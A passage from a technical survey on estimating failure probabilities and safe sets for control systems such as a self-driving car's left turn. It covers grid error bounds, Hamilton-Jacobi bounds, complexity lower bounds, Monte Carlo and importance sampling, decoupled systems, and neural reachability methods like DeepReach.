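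The next sweep then uses values that already contain this error and adds a new one. Abate, Amin and colleagues (2007), in *Computational Approaches to Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, proved that the total grows at most linearly with the number of steps and with the size of the cells. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and Verification*, give the bound in this form, for the probability of staying in a safe region for $N$ steps:

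$$
\text{error} \le N \cdot h \cdot \text{vol} \cdot \delta
$$

Here $\text{vol}$ is the volume of the safe region and $\delta$ is the diameter of the largest cell. $h$ is an upper bound on how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the present state.

The required accuracy therefore determines how fine the grid must be. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires $\delta \le \varepsilon/(N h\,\text{vol})$. On a uniform grid, each additional decimal place of accuracy multiplies the number of cells by $10^d$, which is a thousand for three variables and a million for six.

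Abate and colleagues tested their method on two rooms that share one heater. The thermostat has to keep both rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for 60 time steps, despite random temperature changes and a heater that sometimes switches wrongly. The highest contour on their plot of the probability of success was 0.8 with 9 cells per room, 0.9 with 18, and 0.97 with 36 or 45. For the best starting temperatures, the coarsest grid therefore gave a failure risk of 15–20%, when the true risk was about 3% or less. On another system, a coarse grid could instead underestimate the risk.

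The plots for 36 and 45 cells per room look almost the same, which suggests that the values are nearly right, but the guarantee is much weaker. With the published parameters, $N h\,\text{vol}$ is about 135 per degree, even without the terms for switching the heater. The finest cells have a diameter of 0.14 degrees, so the error bound is 19, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take about 86,000 cells per room, or 7.4 billion for each setting of the heater, compared with the 2,025 that Abate and colleagues used. Their three-room example would need about $3 \times 10^{18}$.

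One cap for the whole region is wasteful if the values change quickly in only a few places. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate therefore compute a separate cap for each cell, then repeatedly split the cell with the largest error bound across its longest side until the bound is small enough. In tests with two, three and four variables, this always took fewer cells than a uniform grid with the same guarantee. But the guaranteed reduction in a cell's diameter from each split falls as variables are added, from 21% with two to 10% with four.

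The left turn has no such cap. Each of the seven disturbances leads to one next state, so the next state has no probability density. Moving a car by a centimetre can turn a near miss into a collision, and the failure probability can jump between neighbouring states. These error bounds therefore don't apply to the two-car table, and running more sweeps wouldn't help measure how far off its values are.

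### Upper and lower values for each cell

The margin in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is easier to bound than a failure probability. Missing a truck by a centimetre and overlapping it by a centimetre are opposite outcomes, but their margins differ by only 2 centimetres.

Standard Hamilton-Jacobi solvers do not guarantee how accurate their answer is on the grid an engineer uses, because their error disappears only as the grid spacing approaches zero. *Computing Sound Lower and Upper Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) gives an example in which a car moving at constant speed has to reach a target without hitting a round obstacle. The car's state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. On a coarse grid, a standard toolbox labelled some states safe that it labelled unsafe on a finer grid.

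Tabbara and colleagues replace each cell's single value with lower and upper bounds that hold for every state in the cell. They first bound the margin. If the margin at the centre is 0.5, the cell's half-width is 0.025, and the margin changes by at most $\sqrt2$ per unit, then the margin is between 0.465 and 0.535 throughout the cell.

To find where the cell can lead, the method then simulates one step from its centre for each control option and draws a box around the result, large enough to contain the next state from anywhere in the cell. Two nearby cars can end up at most 1.35 times as far apart after one step of 0.3 seconds, so the box is 1.35 times as wide as the cell. It touches 8 to 27 cells, all of which count as possible next cells.

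Value iteration then runs twice. If the only goal is to avoid failure, the rules are

$$
\underline V(s) = \min\Big\{\underline g(s),\; \max_u \min_{s'} \underline V(s')\Big\}, \qquad
\overline V(s) = \min\Big\{\overline g(s),\; \max_u \max_{s'} \overline V(s')\Big\},
$$

where $\underline g$ and $\overline g$ are the bounds on the margin and $s'$ ranges over the possible next cells. The lower rule treats the uncertainty about the car's place in the cell like a hostile disturbance. The upper rule assumes that this uncertainty always works out in the car's favour.

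If a cell's final lower value is positive, every state in it is safe. If the upper value is zero or less, every state in it is unsafe. Otherwise the cell stays undecided, and a cautious engineer counts it as unsafe. The unsafe verdict may be wrong if the table includes only some of the possible steering angles, because one of the others might have saved the car. The 2026 revision adds a way to enlarge the box to cover the missing angles.

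The revision also handles early stopping differently. The earlier version discounted future margins and subtracted from every lower value a correction equal to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest drop in the last sweep. With $\gamma = 0.96$ and a drop of 0.001, the correction is 0.024. The revision needs no correction because it uses starting values from which each sweep can only raise the lower table and lower the upper one. Both tables are then valid bounds whenever the sweeps stop.

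When the goal is only to avoid failure, the method uses no discount. The upper table is still valid after every sweep, and if an entry is zero or below after $k$ sweeps, the car will fail within $k$ steps whatever the controller does. For the lower table, the sweeps have to continue until it stops changing. This is certain to happen after finitely many sweeps, because the minimum and maximum only pick numbers already in the table. The valve's failure probability is not guaranteed to stop changing after finitely many sweeps, because averaging creates a new number in every sweep.

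The revision also includes a bound on the total error for the discounted problem. Each table is within

$$
\frac{2L\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta^*}{1-\gamma}
$$

of the true value, where $L$ caps how fast the margins change, $\varepsilon$ is the half-width of a cell, and $\delta^*$ is the stopping threshold. With $L = \sqrt2$, $\varepsilon = 0.026$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, the grid contributes 0.25. A stopping threshold of 0.001 adds only 0.002, so running more sweeps would hardly help.

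Tabbara and colleagues checked this bound in 40 runs on a version of the car problem in which the map wraps around at its edges. The largest gap between the two tables was 63–73% of the guaranteed maximum, so the bound is much tighter than the one for the heated rooms. However, the theorem only holds for this car if $\gamma$ is below 0.74, which means discounting heavily. With $\gamma = 0.7$, a target ten steps away counts for less than 3% of its full value.

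### What the guarantee costs

In the revised experiments, computing both tables for the car took 2.69 and 2.86 seconds in two runs, compared with 8,046 seconds for the standard toolbox. The earlier version of the paper gave 2,529 seconds at the same nominal resolution, so most of the speedup probably comes from better code. The comparison with the toolbox isn't direct either, because the toolbox runs in MATLAB and treats time as continuous, while the new method advances in steps of 0.3 seconds.

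The stated resolution of 0.025 is a half-width, so each cell is 0.05 wide. The map runs from −3 to 3 in both directions, which makes 120 cells per position axis. With 120 cells for the heading as well, the grid has 1.73 million cells. If 0.025 were the full width, the grid would have about eight times as many.

The guarantee covers the car only at the ends of its time steps. At a speed of 1, the car travels 0.3 units per step, and a straight path could cut almost 0.01 units into the obstacle without either end touching it. Extending the method to continuous time is future work. The method also requires a bound on how far apart two nearby states can get in one step. Engineers can derive that bound from the equations of motion, but a black-box simulator doesn't provide it, and an estimate from sampled runs could be too low.

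To decide more cells, Tabbara and colleagues split the undecided ones across their longest side and run value iteration again on the whole grid. They repeat this until every cell is decided or has reached a minimum size. The small cells end up along the boundary between safe and unsafe states, while large cells are enough elsewhere.

That boundary has one dimension fewer than the state space, so covering it at a resolution of $n$ cells per axis takes roughly $n^{d-1}$ cells instead of $n^d$. Splitting therefore reduces the number of cells by a factor of about $n$, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension $d$, and on a five-dimensional system the computation ran out of memory.

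## Whether the exponential cost belongs to the method or to the problem

All the remedies so far keep the grid and reduce the computation it requires. An algorithm without a grid might find the failure probabilities with an amount of computation that grows slowly with the number of variables. Whether such an algorithm can exist depends on how much certainty the engineer wants and how many starting states the answer has to cover.

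### What no deterministic algorithm can avoid

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, counted how many times an algorithm must query the model, however it processes the answers. Their state has $d$ variables, each between 0 and 1, and the control has $m$. Each query specifies a present state, a control and a possible next state, and returns the cost of the present state and the probability density of moving to the next one. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the cost and density can change, but they are otherwise arbitrary. The algorithm can base each query on earlier answers, and it must return the expected discounted cost to within $\varepsilon$ at every state.

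In the worst case, the number of queries grows at least as fast as

$$
\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2d+m}
$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The exponent contains $2d$ because each query names two states. For a fixed system under test there is no control to choose, so the exponent is just $2d$. With six variables, halving the error then multiplies the queries by $2^{12}$, or 4,096. If the system quickly forgets where it started, $(1-\gamma)$ replaces $(1-\gamma)^2$, but the exponent stays the same. Grid methods achieve the same rate, so no deterministic algorithm can beat a good grid by more than a constant factor as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

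A failure probability is not discounted. But if every step ends the run with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the chance of continuing acts as a discount, and the exponent is again $2d$.

The proof changes the model between the queried points, where the algorithm cannot detect the change. With one state variable and no control, the pairs of present and next states fill a square. Suppose every next state is equally likely, so the density is 1 across the square, and the cost of a state is its position between 0 and 1. If the square is divided into 100 cells and the algorithm makes 25 queries, at least 75 cells contain no query. In many of those cells, one can add a small pyramid to the density where the next state has a low cost and subtract an equal pyramid where it has a high cost. Runs in the altered model have a lower cost, but all 25 queries get the same answers, so the algorithm returns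 the same result for both models. If the true costs differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, that result is off by more than $\varepsilon$ for at least one model.

A single pyramid would hardly change the cost, so the proof needs many. With six variables, the same cell width gives $10^{12}$ cells, and 250 billion queries would still leave three quarters of them without a query.

The theorem gives a growth rate with a tiny constant in front. With the constants from the proof, six variables and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound rules nothing out until the required error is as small as roughly $10^{-8}$. A sharper proof might rule out more, but this one can't show that a rough five-car table is infeasible. The theorem also applies only to computing the values. Chow and Tsitsiklis had extended it to finding a near-optimal controller, but they withdrew their short argument for that extension in *Errata “The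 Complexity of Dynamic Programming”* (2007). They said there that the claim is most likely true.

A deterministic algorithm would need the same exponential number of queries for a single starting state as for every state, because the hidden pyramids lower the cost at all states at once. Asking for a small average error instead of a small maximum error doesn't reduce this number either, as Chow and Tsitsiklis point out.

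### Random grids

The theorem does not rule out algorithms that use random numbers and are allowed to be wrong occasionally. Rust (1997) proved in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* that such an algorithm avoids the exponential growth in computation for a class of problems with continuous states and finitely many actions.

The algorithm draws $N$ random states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ once and runs value iteration on those alone. For the failure probability of a fixed system, the update would be

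$$
v(s) = \frac{\sum_k p(s_k \mid s)\, v(s_k)}{\sum_k p(s_k \mid s)},
$$

where $p(s_k \mid s)$ is the density of moving from $s$ to $s_k$. This is a weighted average over the sampled states, and the error of such an average shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ in any number of dimensions. Rust showed that the largest error over all states shrinks at the same rate, with a constant that grows only in proportion to $d$. The algorithm therefore needs about $d^2/\big((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$ states. A sweep compares every pair of them, so the total work grows like

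$$
\frac{d^4}{(1-\gamma)^8\,\varepsilon^4}.
$$

Going from six variables to twelve multiplies this by 16, while it squares the size of a grid.

The formula also works for states outside the sample, so the algorithm needs no interpolation. Approximating an arbitrary smooth function from its values at scattered points would itself take exponential computation, even if the points were random. Rust notes that an earlier Monte Carlo method by Keane and Wolpin fails to break the curse of dimensionality for this reason.

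The left-turn problem is outside Rust's class because its next state can take only seven values and so has no density. A random sample of states would almost surely contain none of those seven.

A density alone isn't enough, though. Suppose that in one step each variable can move only within a window a tenth as wide as its full range. With six variables, the possible next states fill a millionth of the state space. A sample of 1,000 random states would probably contain none of them, so the update would have nothing to average. With $d$ variables, it takes about $10^d$ random states to expect even one in the window, so the number of samples needed again grows exponentially. Rust's full bound reflects this growth through a factor of $K_p^4$, where $K_p$ is an upper limit on the density. Here the density reaches a million, so the factor is at least $10^{24}$.

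Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, proved that this problem affects nearly all high-dimensional systems. Bray showed that Rust's argument depends on the cap on the density, which Rust had introduced as a notational convenience. If the cap grows only polynomially with $d$, only about $\log d$ of the $d$ variables can depend meaningfully on the past. The others must behave almost like fresh random draws at every step.

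This is because densities multiply. In the window example, each variable that depends on the past multiplies the joint density by 10, so a cap of $d^3$ allows three such variables out of 10, six out of 100 and nine out of 1,000.

Proving that Rust's method works is easier if the values only have to be good at almost every state, but this doesn't enlarge the class of problems it works for by much. *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (Bray, 2021) shows that sampling the states from a different distribution doesn't help either.

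Bray's objection seems decisive for vehicles. A car's position 0.18 seconds from now depends almost entirely on its current position and speed, so nearly every variable depends on the past. But the result applies to Rust's algorithm, and another randomised algorithm might do better on systems with some other helpful structure.

A compact approximation of the values can also exist when nobody knows an efficient way to compute it. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (Jentzen and two co-authors, 2025) proves that, for finitely many actions and suitable dynamics, a neural network can approximate the values with a number of parameters that grows only polynomially in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The proof guarantees that a small enough network exists, but not that training will find it.

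### One start instead of every start

If the engineer only needs the failure probability from one chosen start, counting failures in plain simulated runs (the Monte Carlo method) is much simpler. With $N$ runs and a true probability of $p$, the relative standard error of the estimate is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,N}}.
$$

The formula doesn't include the number of state variables. For $p = 0.001$ and a relative standard error of 10%, it gives $N = 0.999/(0.001 \times 0.01) = 99{,}900$, or about 100,000 runs. Around 100 of them will fail, and the estimate will be within 10% of the true value about two thirds of the time.

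If each run of the left turn with five cars lasts twenty steps and the simulator takes a microsecond per step, the 100,000 runs finish in two seconds, compared with about 900 years for the table. Simulating five cars would be slower than simulating two, but not exponentially slower.

Value iteration takes fewer simulator steps than Monte Carlo, however, when the table is small and the engineer needs estimates for many starting states. With two cars, filling the table takes 5.7 million steps, which is less than Monte Carlo needs for three starting states. Estimating all 810,000 states separately with Monte Carlo would take 1.6 trillion steps, or 19 days. The table has a grid error that the Monte Carlo runs don't have, but avoiding that error probably doesn't justify the extra steps.

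The theorem of Chow and Tsitsiklis covers only deterministic algorithms, so Monte Carlo doesn't contradict it. Monte Carlo also doesn't need a more informative simulator than the theorem assumes. With the same kind of query, an algorithm can generate a run by proposing random next states and accepting each with a probability proportional to its density. If the density changes by at most $K$ across the state space, it never exceeds $1+K$, so each step takes about $1+K$ proposals on average, regardless of the number of variables.

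For a fixed system and a single starting state, the computation therefore grows exponentially because the answer must be guaranteed in the worst case. An engineer who accepts a small chance of error can avoid this growth with a randomized method. Randomness isn't enough in general when the engineer needs an answer at every state. If every run ended after one step, the failure probability could be any smooth function of the starting state with values between 0 and 1. Tabulating that function would be the function-approximation problem that takes exponential computation even with random points.

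What remains for a single start is the cost of rare failures. At the same 10% relative standard error, twenty steps per run and a microsecond per step:

| Failure probability | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 thousand | 2 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 33 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 23 days |

A detailed simulator that takes a millisecond per step would need 63 years for the last row. Importance sampling, which makes failures more common in simulation and corrects for this afterwards, can reduce the number of runs.

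Random runs also don't settle whether an adversary could force failure. If only one of the 80 quadrillion disturbance sequences in 3.6 seconds leads to a collision, 100,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. Choosing the best controller from a continuous range is hard for a similar reason. Rust cites a 1977 proof by Yudin and Nemirovsky that randomness doesn't remove the exponential growth in computation for general nonlinear optimisation, and concludes that the same is true of decision problems with a continuous range of actions.

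### Discrete systems with a short description

An algorithm can in principle visit every state of a discrete system, but whether its running time counts as exponential depends on how the input describes the system. If the input is a complete list of states and transitions, linear programming takes polynomial time in the length of the list. Engineers rarely write such a list, and instead describe each variable and the rule by which it changes. A hundred yes-or-no variables with short rules might fit on a few pages, while the list of their joint states would have about $10^{30}$ entries.

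Michael Littman proved in 1997 that for systems described this way, deciding whether some controller can reach a goal with at least a given probability is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and a problem in the class is complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Some problems in EXPTIME provably take more than polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for Littman's problem would solve those in polynomial time too, so no such algorithm exists.

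The problem is hard because variables can work like a computer's memory. A hundred binary variables can count through $2^{100}$ steps, and whether the run fails can depend on a computation that finishes only at the last step. No short calculation can predict the outcome of every such system.

For a fixed driving program with random disturbances, the proven result is weaker. Deciding whether the failure probability exceeds a threshold is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Most researchers expect these hardest problems to take exponential time, but nobody has proved that they take more than polynomial time.

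The problem can remain hard even when every state is listed. Chatterjee and colleagues mention that computing an optimal policy for a given number of steps is also EXPTIME-complete. The number of steps can be written compactly in binary, so one billion takes only 30 digits, but value iteration then needs a billion sweeps.

These results are about the hardest systems that a short description can express. For example, if the driving program's ten modules never interact, an engineer can analyse them one at a time, covering 40 states in total instead of a million.

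A system with few underlying states can also generate a vast number of possible observations, as when a camera films a simple scene. Rohatgi and Foster (2025) study such problems in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*. If each observation identifies its underlying state, the amount of data needed to explore the system depends on the number of underlying states and on how complicated the mapping from observations to states can be, not on the number of possible observations. The computing time is harder to bound, because the algorithm still has to learn the mapping.

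### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Other lower bounds depend on unproved assumptions, and a popular one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines the hypothesis as the claim that, for some constant $c > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{cn}$, up to a polynomial factor. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that take $2^{o(n)}$ time, which is faster than $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$ once $n$ is large enough.

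The refutation affects research on linear function approximation, a common alternative to the table. This method computes a state's value as a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance and closing speed of another car, so an algorithm only has to find the weights. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) showed that, if the randomised version of the hypothesis holds, learning a good policy can take exponential time even when the optimal values have exactly this form and the system is deterministic. Under that version, even algorithms that may err with probability 1/3 need $2^{cn}$ time. The new algorithms refute it too, so the 2023 proof no longer supports its bound.

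An earlier paper, *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives two bounds for the same kind of problem, and only the one that relies on the randomised hypothesis is affected. The other shows that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless NP = RP, meaning that randomised algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) also relies on the randomised hypothesis. Rohatgi and Foster's hardness result relies on cryptographic assumptions.

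| Result | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Query bound of Chow and Tsitsiklis | none | none |
| EXPTIME-completeness with a controller | none | none |
| More than polynomial time for a fixed system with a short description | P ≠ PSPACE | none |
| More than polynomial time with linear values (2022) | NP ≠ RP | none |
| Exponential time with linear values (2023) | randomised hypothesis | support lost |

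Losing the 2023 bound doesn't make the learning problem easy. The proof translates 3-SAT into a learning problem, and that translation still works, so learning can't be much easier than 3-SAT. The new algorithms also save very little time. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, gives their running time as $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ when the number of conditions is proportional to the number of variables, $n$. For a million variables, $\sqrt{\log_2 n}$ is about 4.5, so even without the hidden constant the exponent would be over 200,000. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

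*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) recommends replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Roughly, it holds that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time $2^{n^c}$ for any $c$ below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually exceeds $n^c$ for every such $c$. The hypothesis probably implies a slightly weaker version of the 2023 bound.

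## Ways to avoid listing every state and what each gives up

The lower bounds describe the hardest systems, but the systems engineers test usually have structure that those lack. Their parts may not affect each other, or their failure probability may vary smoothly enough for a small neural network to represent. Engineers can use this structure to avoid listing every state, but they have to give up something the table provides.

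### Leaving out what the start rules out

If every run begins in the same state, some variables may never change. Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, in *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a factory that makes and assembles parts. If it starts without enough material for two of the parts, those parts can never become ready, and the product assembled from them can never be finished. Fixing these three yes-or-no variables at their starting values cuts the number of states to one eighth.

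The algorithm reads the rule for each variable and works out which values the variable can reach and which combinations of values can't occur together. It does this without visiting the joint states. Checking larger combinations rules out more states but takes longer.

The values for the chosen start stay exact, but the table no longer covers other starts. The method also needs a written rule for each variable, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide. In traffic it would probably save little, because every car's position and speed keep changing.

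### Systems that split into independent parts

A system is *decoupled* if its state splits into parts, and each part's next state depends only on that part's state, control input and disturbance. If the system fails whenever any part fails, the engineer can solve each part separately. For example, if two independent modules each fail with probability 0.1, the system fails with probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

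*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) treats the harder case, in which the system fails only when every part is in its own failure set at the same time. In one example, a drone tries to avoid another drone. Their relative motion has an east-west part and a north-south part, each with a position and a velocity, and the drones collide only if they are close in both directions at once.

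Let $V_i$ be the margin of part $i$ at a given moment if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. The margin of the whole system at that moment is then

$$
V = \max_i V_i .
$$

The controller only has to keep one part out of its failure set, so it can guarantee the largest of these margins. It can't guarantee more, because the disturbance can reduce the margin as much as possible in every part at the same time.

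With 100 points per axis, the four-variable grid has 100 million points, while the two separate grids have 10,000 points each. In general, the number of grid points falls from $n^d$ to roughly $n^{d'}$, where $d'$ is the number of variables in the largest part.

This combination is exact for failure at one given moment. Chen and Tomlin then take the smallest combined margin over all moments up to the time limit, and present the result as exact for failure at any time. This step can miss failures if the controller can choose when to enter the failure set. Suppose a car must drive forward at between 1 and 2 metres per second, so it is certain to hit a barrier that stands from 5 to 6 metres ahead. The calculation considers each moment separately, and at any single moment some speed puts the car outside the barrier. At 1 metre per second the car doesn't reach the barrier until 5 seconds have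 passed, and at 2 metres per second it would be past the barrier after 3. The smallest margin over all moments is 1.3 metres, so the calculation labels the start safe.

In any case, traffic is not decoupled, because the self-driving car is part of every encounter. When it brakes for one driver, its distance to all the others changes.

### Drawing failures in proportion to their probability

Corso and colleagues split traffic into pairs of cars anyway and accept an approximation. Their aim is to generate many realistic failures, so they first derive a rule for sampling disturbances that would do this perfectly if the failure probabilities $v(s)$ were known:

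$$
\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)} .
$$

The rule makes a disturbance more likely if it leads to a more dangerous state. The probabilities add up to 1 because $v(s)$ is the sum of $p(x \mid s)\,v(s')$ over all disturbances.

Take a run that starts in $s_0$, passes through $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and ends in a failure state $s_N$. Write $v_t$ for the failure probability of the state after step $t$, and $p_t$ for the true probability of the disturbance in step $t$. The rule generates this run with probability

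$$
\frac{p_1 v_1}{v_0} \cdot \frac{p_2 v_2}{v_1} \cdots \frac{p_N v_N}{v_{N-1}}
= \frac{v_N}{v_0}\; p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N
= \frac{p(\text{run})}{v_0} .
$$

Every intermediate $v$ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. Only $v_0$ and $v_N$ remain, and $v_N$ is 1 for a run that ends in failure. Since $v_0$ is the same for all runs from the same start, a failure that is twice as probable in reality is also twice as probable in the sample. A run that ends safely has $v_N = 0$, so the rule never generates it.

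In the five-position chain, the values at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. From position 3, the rule always moves left, because moving right would end the run safely. From position 2, it moves left with probability 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.75, and from position 1, with probability 0.5 × 1 / 0.75 = 2/3. The direct path from position 2 to failure has probability 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2. This matches the path's share of failures under a fair coin, where the path has probability 1/4 and half of all runs from position 2 fail.

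The rule requires the values the engineer is trying to find, but approximate values are enough to guide the search. The engineer can then estimate the failure probability by weighting each failed run by its true probability divided by its probability under the rule. This estimate is correct on average, provided the approximation never assigns 0 to a state from which failure is possible. If it did, the sampler would avoid that state, and the estimate would leave out failures reached through it.

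### Five cars as four pairs

For two cars, Corso and colleagues computed the approximate values on the grid of 810,000 states. For five cars, they solved four two-car problems, each with the self-driving car and one other driver. Four tables of that size have 3.24 million entries in total, compared with 590 trillion for the joint grid.

They combine the four values with a learned weighting:

$$
\tilde v(s) = w_0(s)\, v_{\text{base}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i(s)\, v_i(s^{(i)}) .
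$$

Here $s^{(i)}$ is the part of the state that describes the self-driving car and driver $i$. One small neural network computes the weights, which depend on the state and add up to 1. A second network, $v_{\text{base}}$, learns a separate estimate from the full state, for situations where no pair gives a good answer.

The two networks learn from simulated runs of the full five-car scene, which use the sampling rule with the current estimate $\tilde v$ in place of $v$. Every state in a safe run gets a training target of 0. In a failed run, each state's target is the true probability of the disturbances that follow it divided by their probability under the rule. On average these targets equal the failure probability, so fitting the networks to them improves the estimate, and a better estimate produces more failures to learn from.

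A weighted average of the pair values can't exceed the largest of them. If two drivers independently threaten a collision with probability 0.1 each, the true risk is 0.19, but the pairs can contribute at most 0.1, and only the base network can supply the rest.

Corso and colleagues compared their sampler with plain Monte Carlo runs, with uniform sampling (which makes all disturbances equally likely), and with the cross-entropy method, which optimises a sampling distribution for finding failures:

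| Method | Failure rate, two cars | Log-likelihood | Failure rate, five cars | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.008 | −0.31 | 0.0011 | −0.44 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.050 | −5.29 | 0.033 | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.009 | −0.45 | 0.0027 | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming | 0.167 | −0.66 | 0.222 | −0.95 |

With five cars, the new sampler found failures about 200 times as often as plain runs and nearly seven times as often as uniform sampling. In one failure, an approaching car switched on its turn signal but drove straight on, and the self-driving car pulled out in front of it.

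The log-likelihood measures how probable the disturbances in the failed runs were, and seems to be an average per time step. Uniform sampling finds failures full of rare events, which are less useful to an engineer. The new sampler does far better but still produces too many improbable failures. Plain runs produce failures in their true proportions, so a perfect sampler should match their log-likelihood when given the same mix of starting states. The new sampler's log-likelihood is −0.66, well below the −0.31 of plain runs. Some of that gap may come from the starting states, because plain runs fail mostly from the dangerous ones.

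To keep the five-car problem manageable, Corso and colleagues disturbed only one driver per step, which cut the number of possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28. The sampler therefore can't find a crash that needs two drivers to err in the same 0.18-second step, although one driver can err right after another.

A high failure rate doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are right. The sampler compares the values of possible next states, so halving every estimate outside the failure set would hardly change its choices until the last step before a crash. With exact values, every run would fail if it began in a state from which failure is possible. The failure rate therefore also shows that the estimates are far from exact, unless failure was impossible from most of the starts. Corso and colleagues left estimating the failure probability with their sampler for future work.

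### Training a network on the reachability equation

Analyzing traffic one pair of vehicles at a time can miss a whole type of collision. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) studied a pursuer that tries to make two other vehicles crash, either into it or into each other. The pairwise solutions label some positions safe because each vehicle could escape the pursuer if it were alone, but from those positions the escape routes make the two vehicles collide.

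DeepReach solves the joint problem with nine state variables. It replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns the margin $V$. For a run that ends at time $T$, the correct margin satisfies the continuous-time version of the rule for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

$$
\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(s,u,d),\;\; g(s) - V \Big\} = 0,
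\qquad V(s,T) = g(s).
$$

Here $f$ is the rate at which the state changes, and $\nabla V$ is the vector of slopes of $V$ along each state variable. The first term is the rate at which $V$ changes along a run in which both sides play their best. It is zero while the closest approach to failure still lies ahead. If the closest approach is now, the second term is zero instead, because the run's margin equals the present margin $g(s)$.

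When the network gets the margin wrong, the left-hand side is generally not zero, and its value is called the *residual*. Training makes the residual small at randomly chosen states and times, so it needs no correct margins as examples. Some wrong functions, such as a low enough constant, also satisfy the first equation, so Bansal and Tomlin first train the network to return $g(s)$ at the final time, where the answer is known. They then train it on gradually earlier times, with about 65,000 random states in each training step.

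The choice of network matters because the residual depends on the network's slopes. The common ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their slopes jump from one piece to the next. DeepReach uses sine activations instead, and its mean squared error was about ten times smaller than with the alternatives.

On a three-variable chase between two vehicles, DeepReach put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Bansal and Tomlin then described the same chase with six variables, using each vehicle's position and heading instead of the difference between them. The accuracy was about the same, and training took 17 hours instead of 16. Training took 20 hours for a nine-variable chase and 25 for a ten-variable problem with two cars and a narrow passage.

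The six-variable test is easier than it looks, because the answer still depends on only three differences. Bansal and Tomlin conclude that the computation needed depends on how complicated the value function is, not directly on the number of variables. They don't expect DeepReach to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suspect that many robotic systems have a simpler underlying structure.

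DeepReach gives up the grid's predictable accuracy. A small residual at the sampled points doesn't rule out a large error elsewhere, and the network can label an unsafe state safe. DeepReach also can't treat the system as a black box, because the max and min in the equation require a formula for $f$. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) notes that neural methods typically also assume formulas for the best control and the worst disturbance.

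### Checking the learned set

An engineer can test the network's safe set by simulating the controller that the slopes of $V$ define. This controller always steers towards larger margins. If it crashes from a state labelled safe, the engineer can't trust that label.

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, turn this into a procedure. They sample $N$ random states that the network labels safe and simulate the controller from each. If some runs fail, they find the failed start with the highest learned margin and count only states above that margin as safe. They repeat this with new samples until no run fails. If

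$$
N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\Big),
$$

then with probability at least $1-\beta$, no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining safe set is unsafe. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, the formula gives 75,683 runs per round. The number of state variables doesn't appear in it, for the same reason that it doesn't appear in the error of a Monte Carlo estimate.

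In a problem with nine state variables, where three cars must avoid each other, the check removed 26% of the learned safe set. It removed nothing in one three-variable problem and 10% in another. About five of a million new samples from the reduced nine-variable set failed.

The guarantee covers the safe set as a whole. It allows one state in a thousand to be unsafe, and those states may lie together in a region the system often visits. A single threshold can also exclude safe states unnecessarily. In a deliberately undertrained example, errors near one heading forced Lin and Bansal to shrink the safe set at all headings, and using separate thresholds for ten groups of states increased its volume by 35%. They tested the method without an adversarial disturbance, since simulating one would first require finding the worst case.

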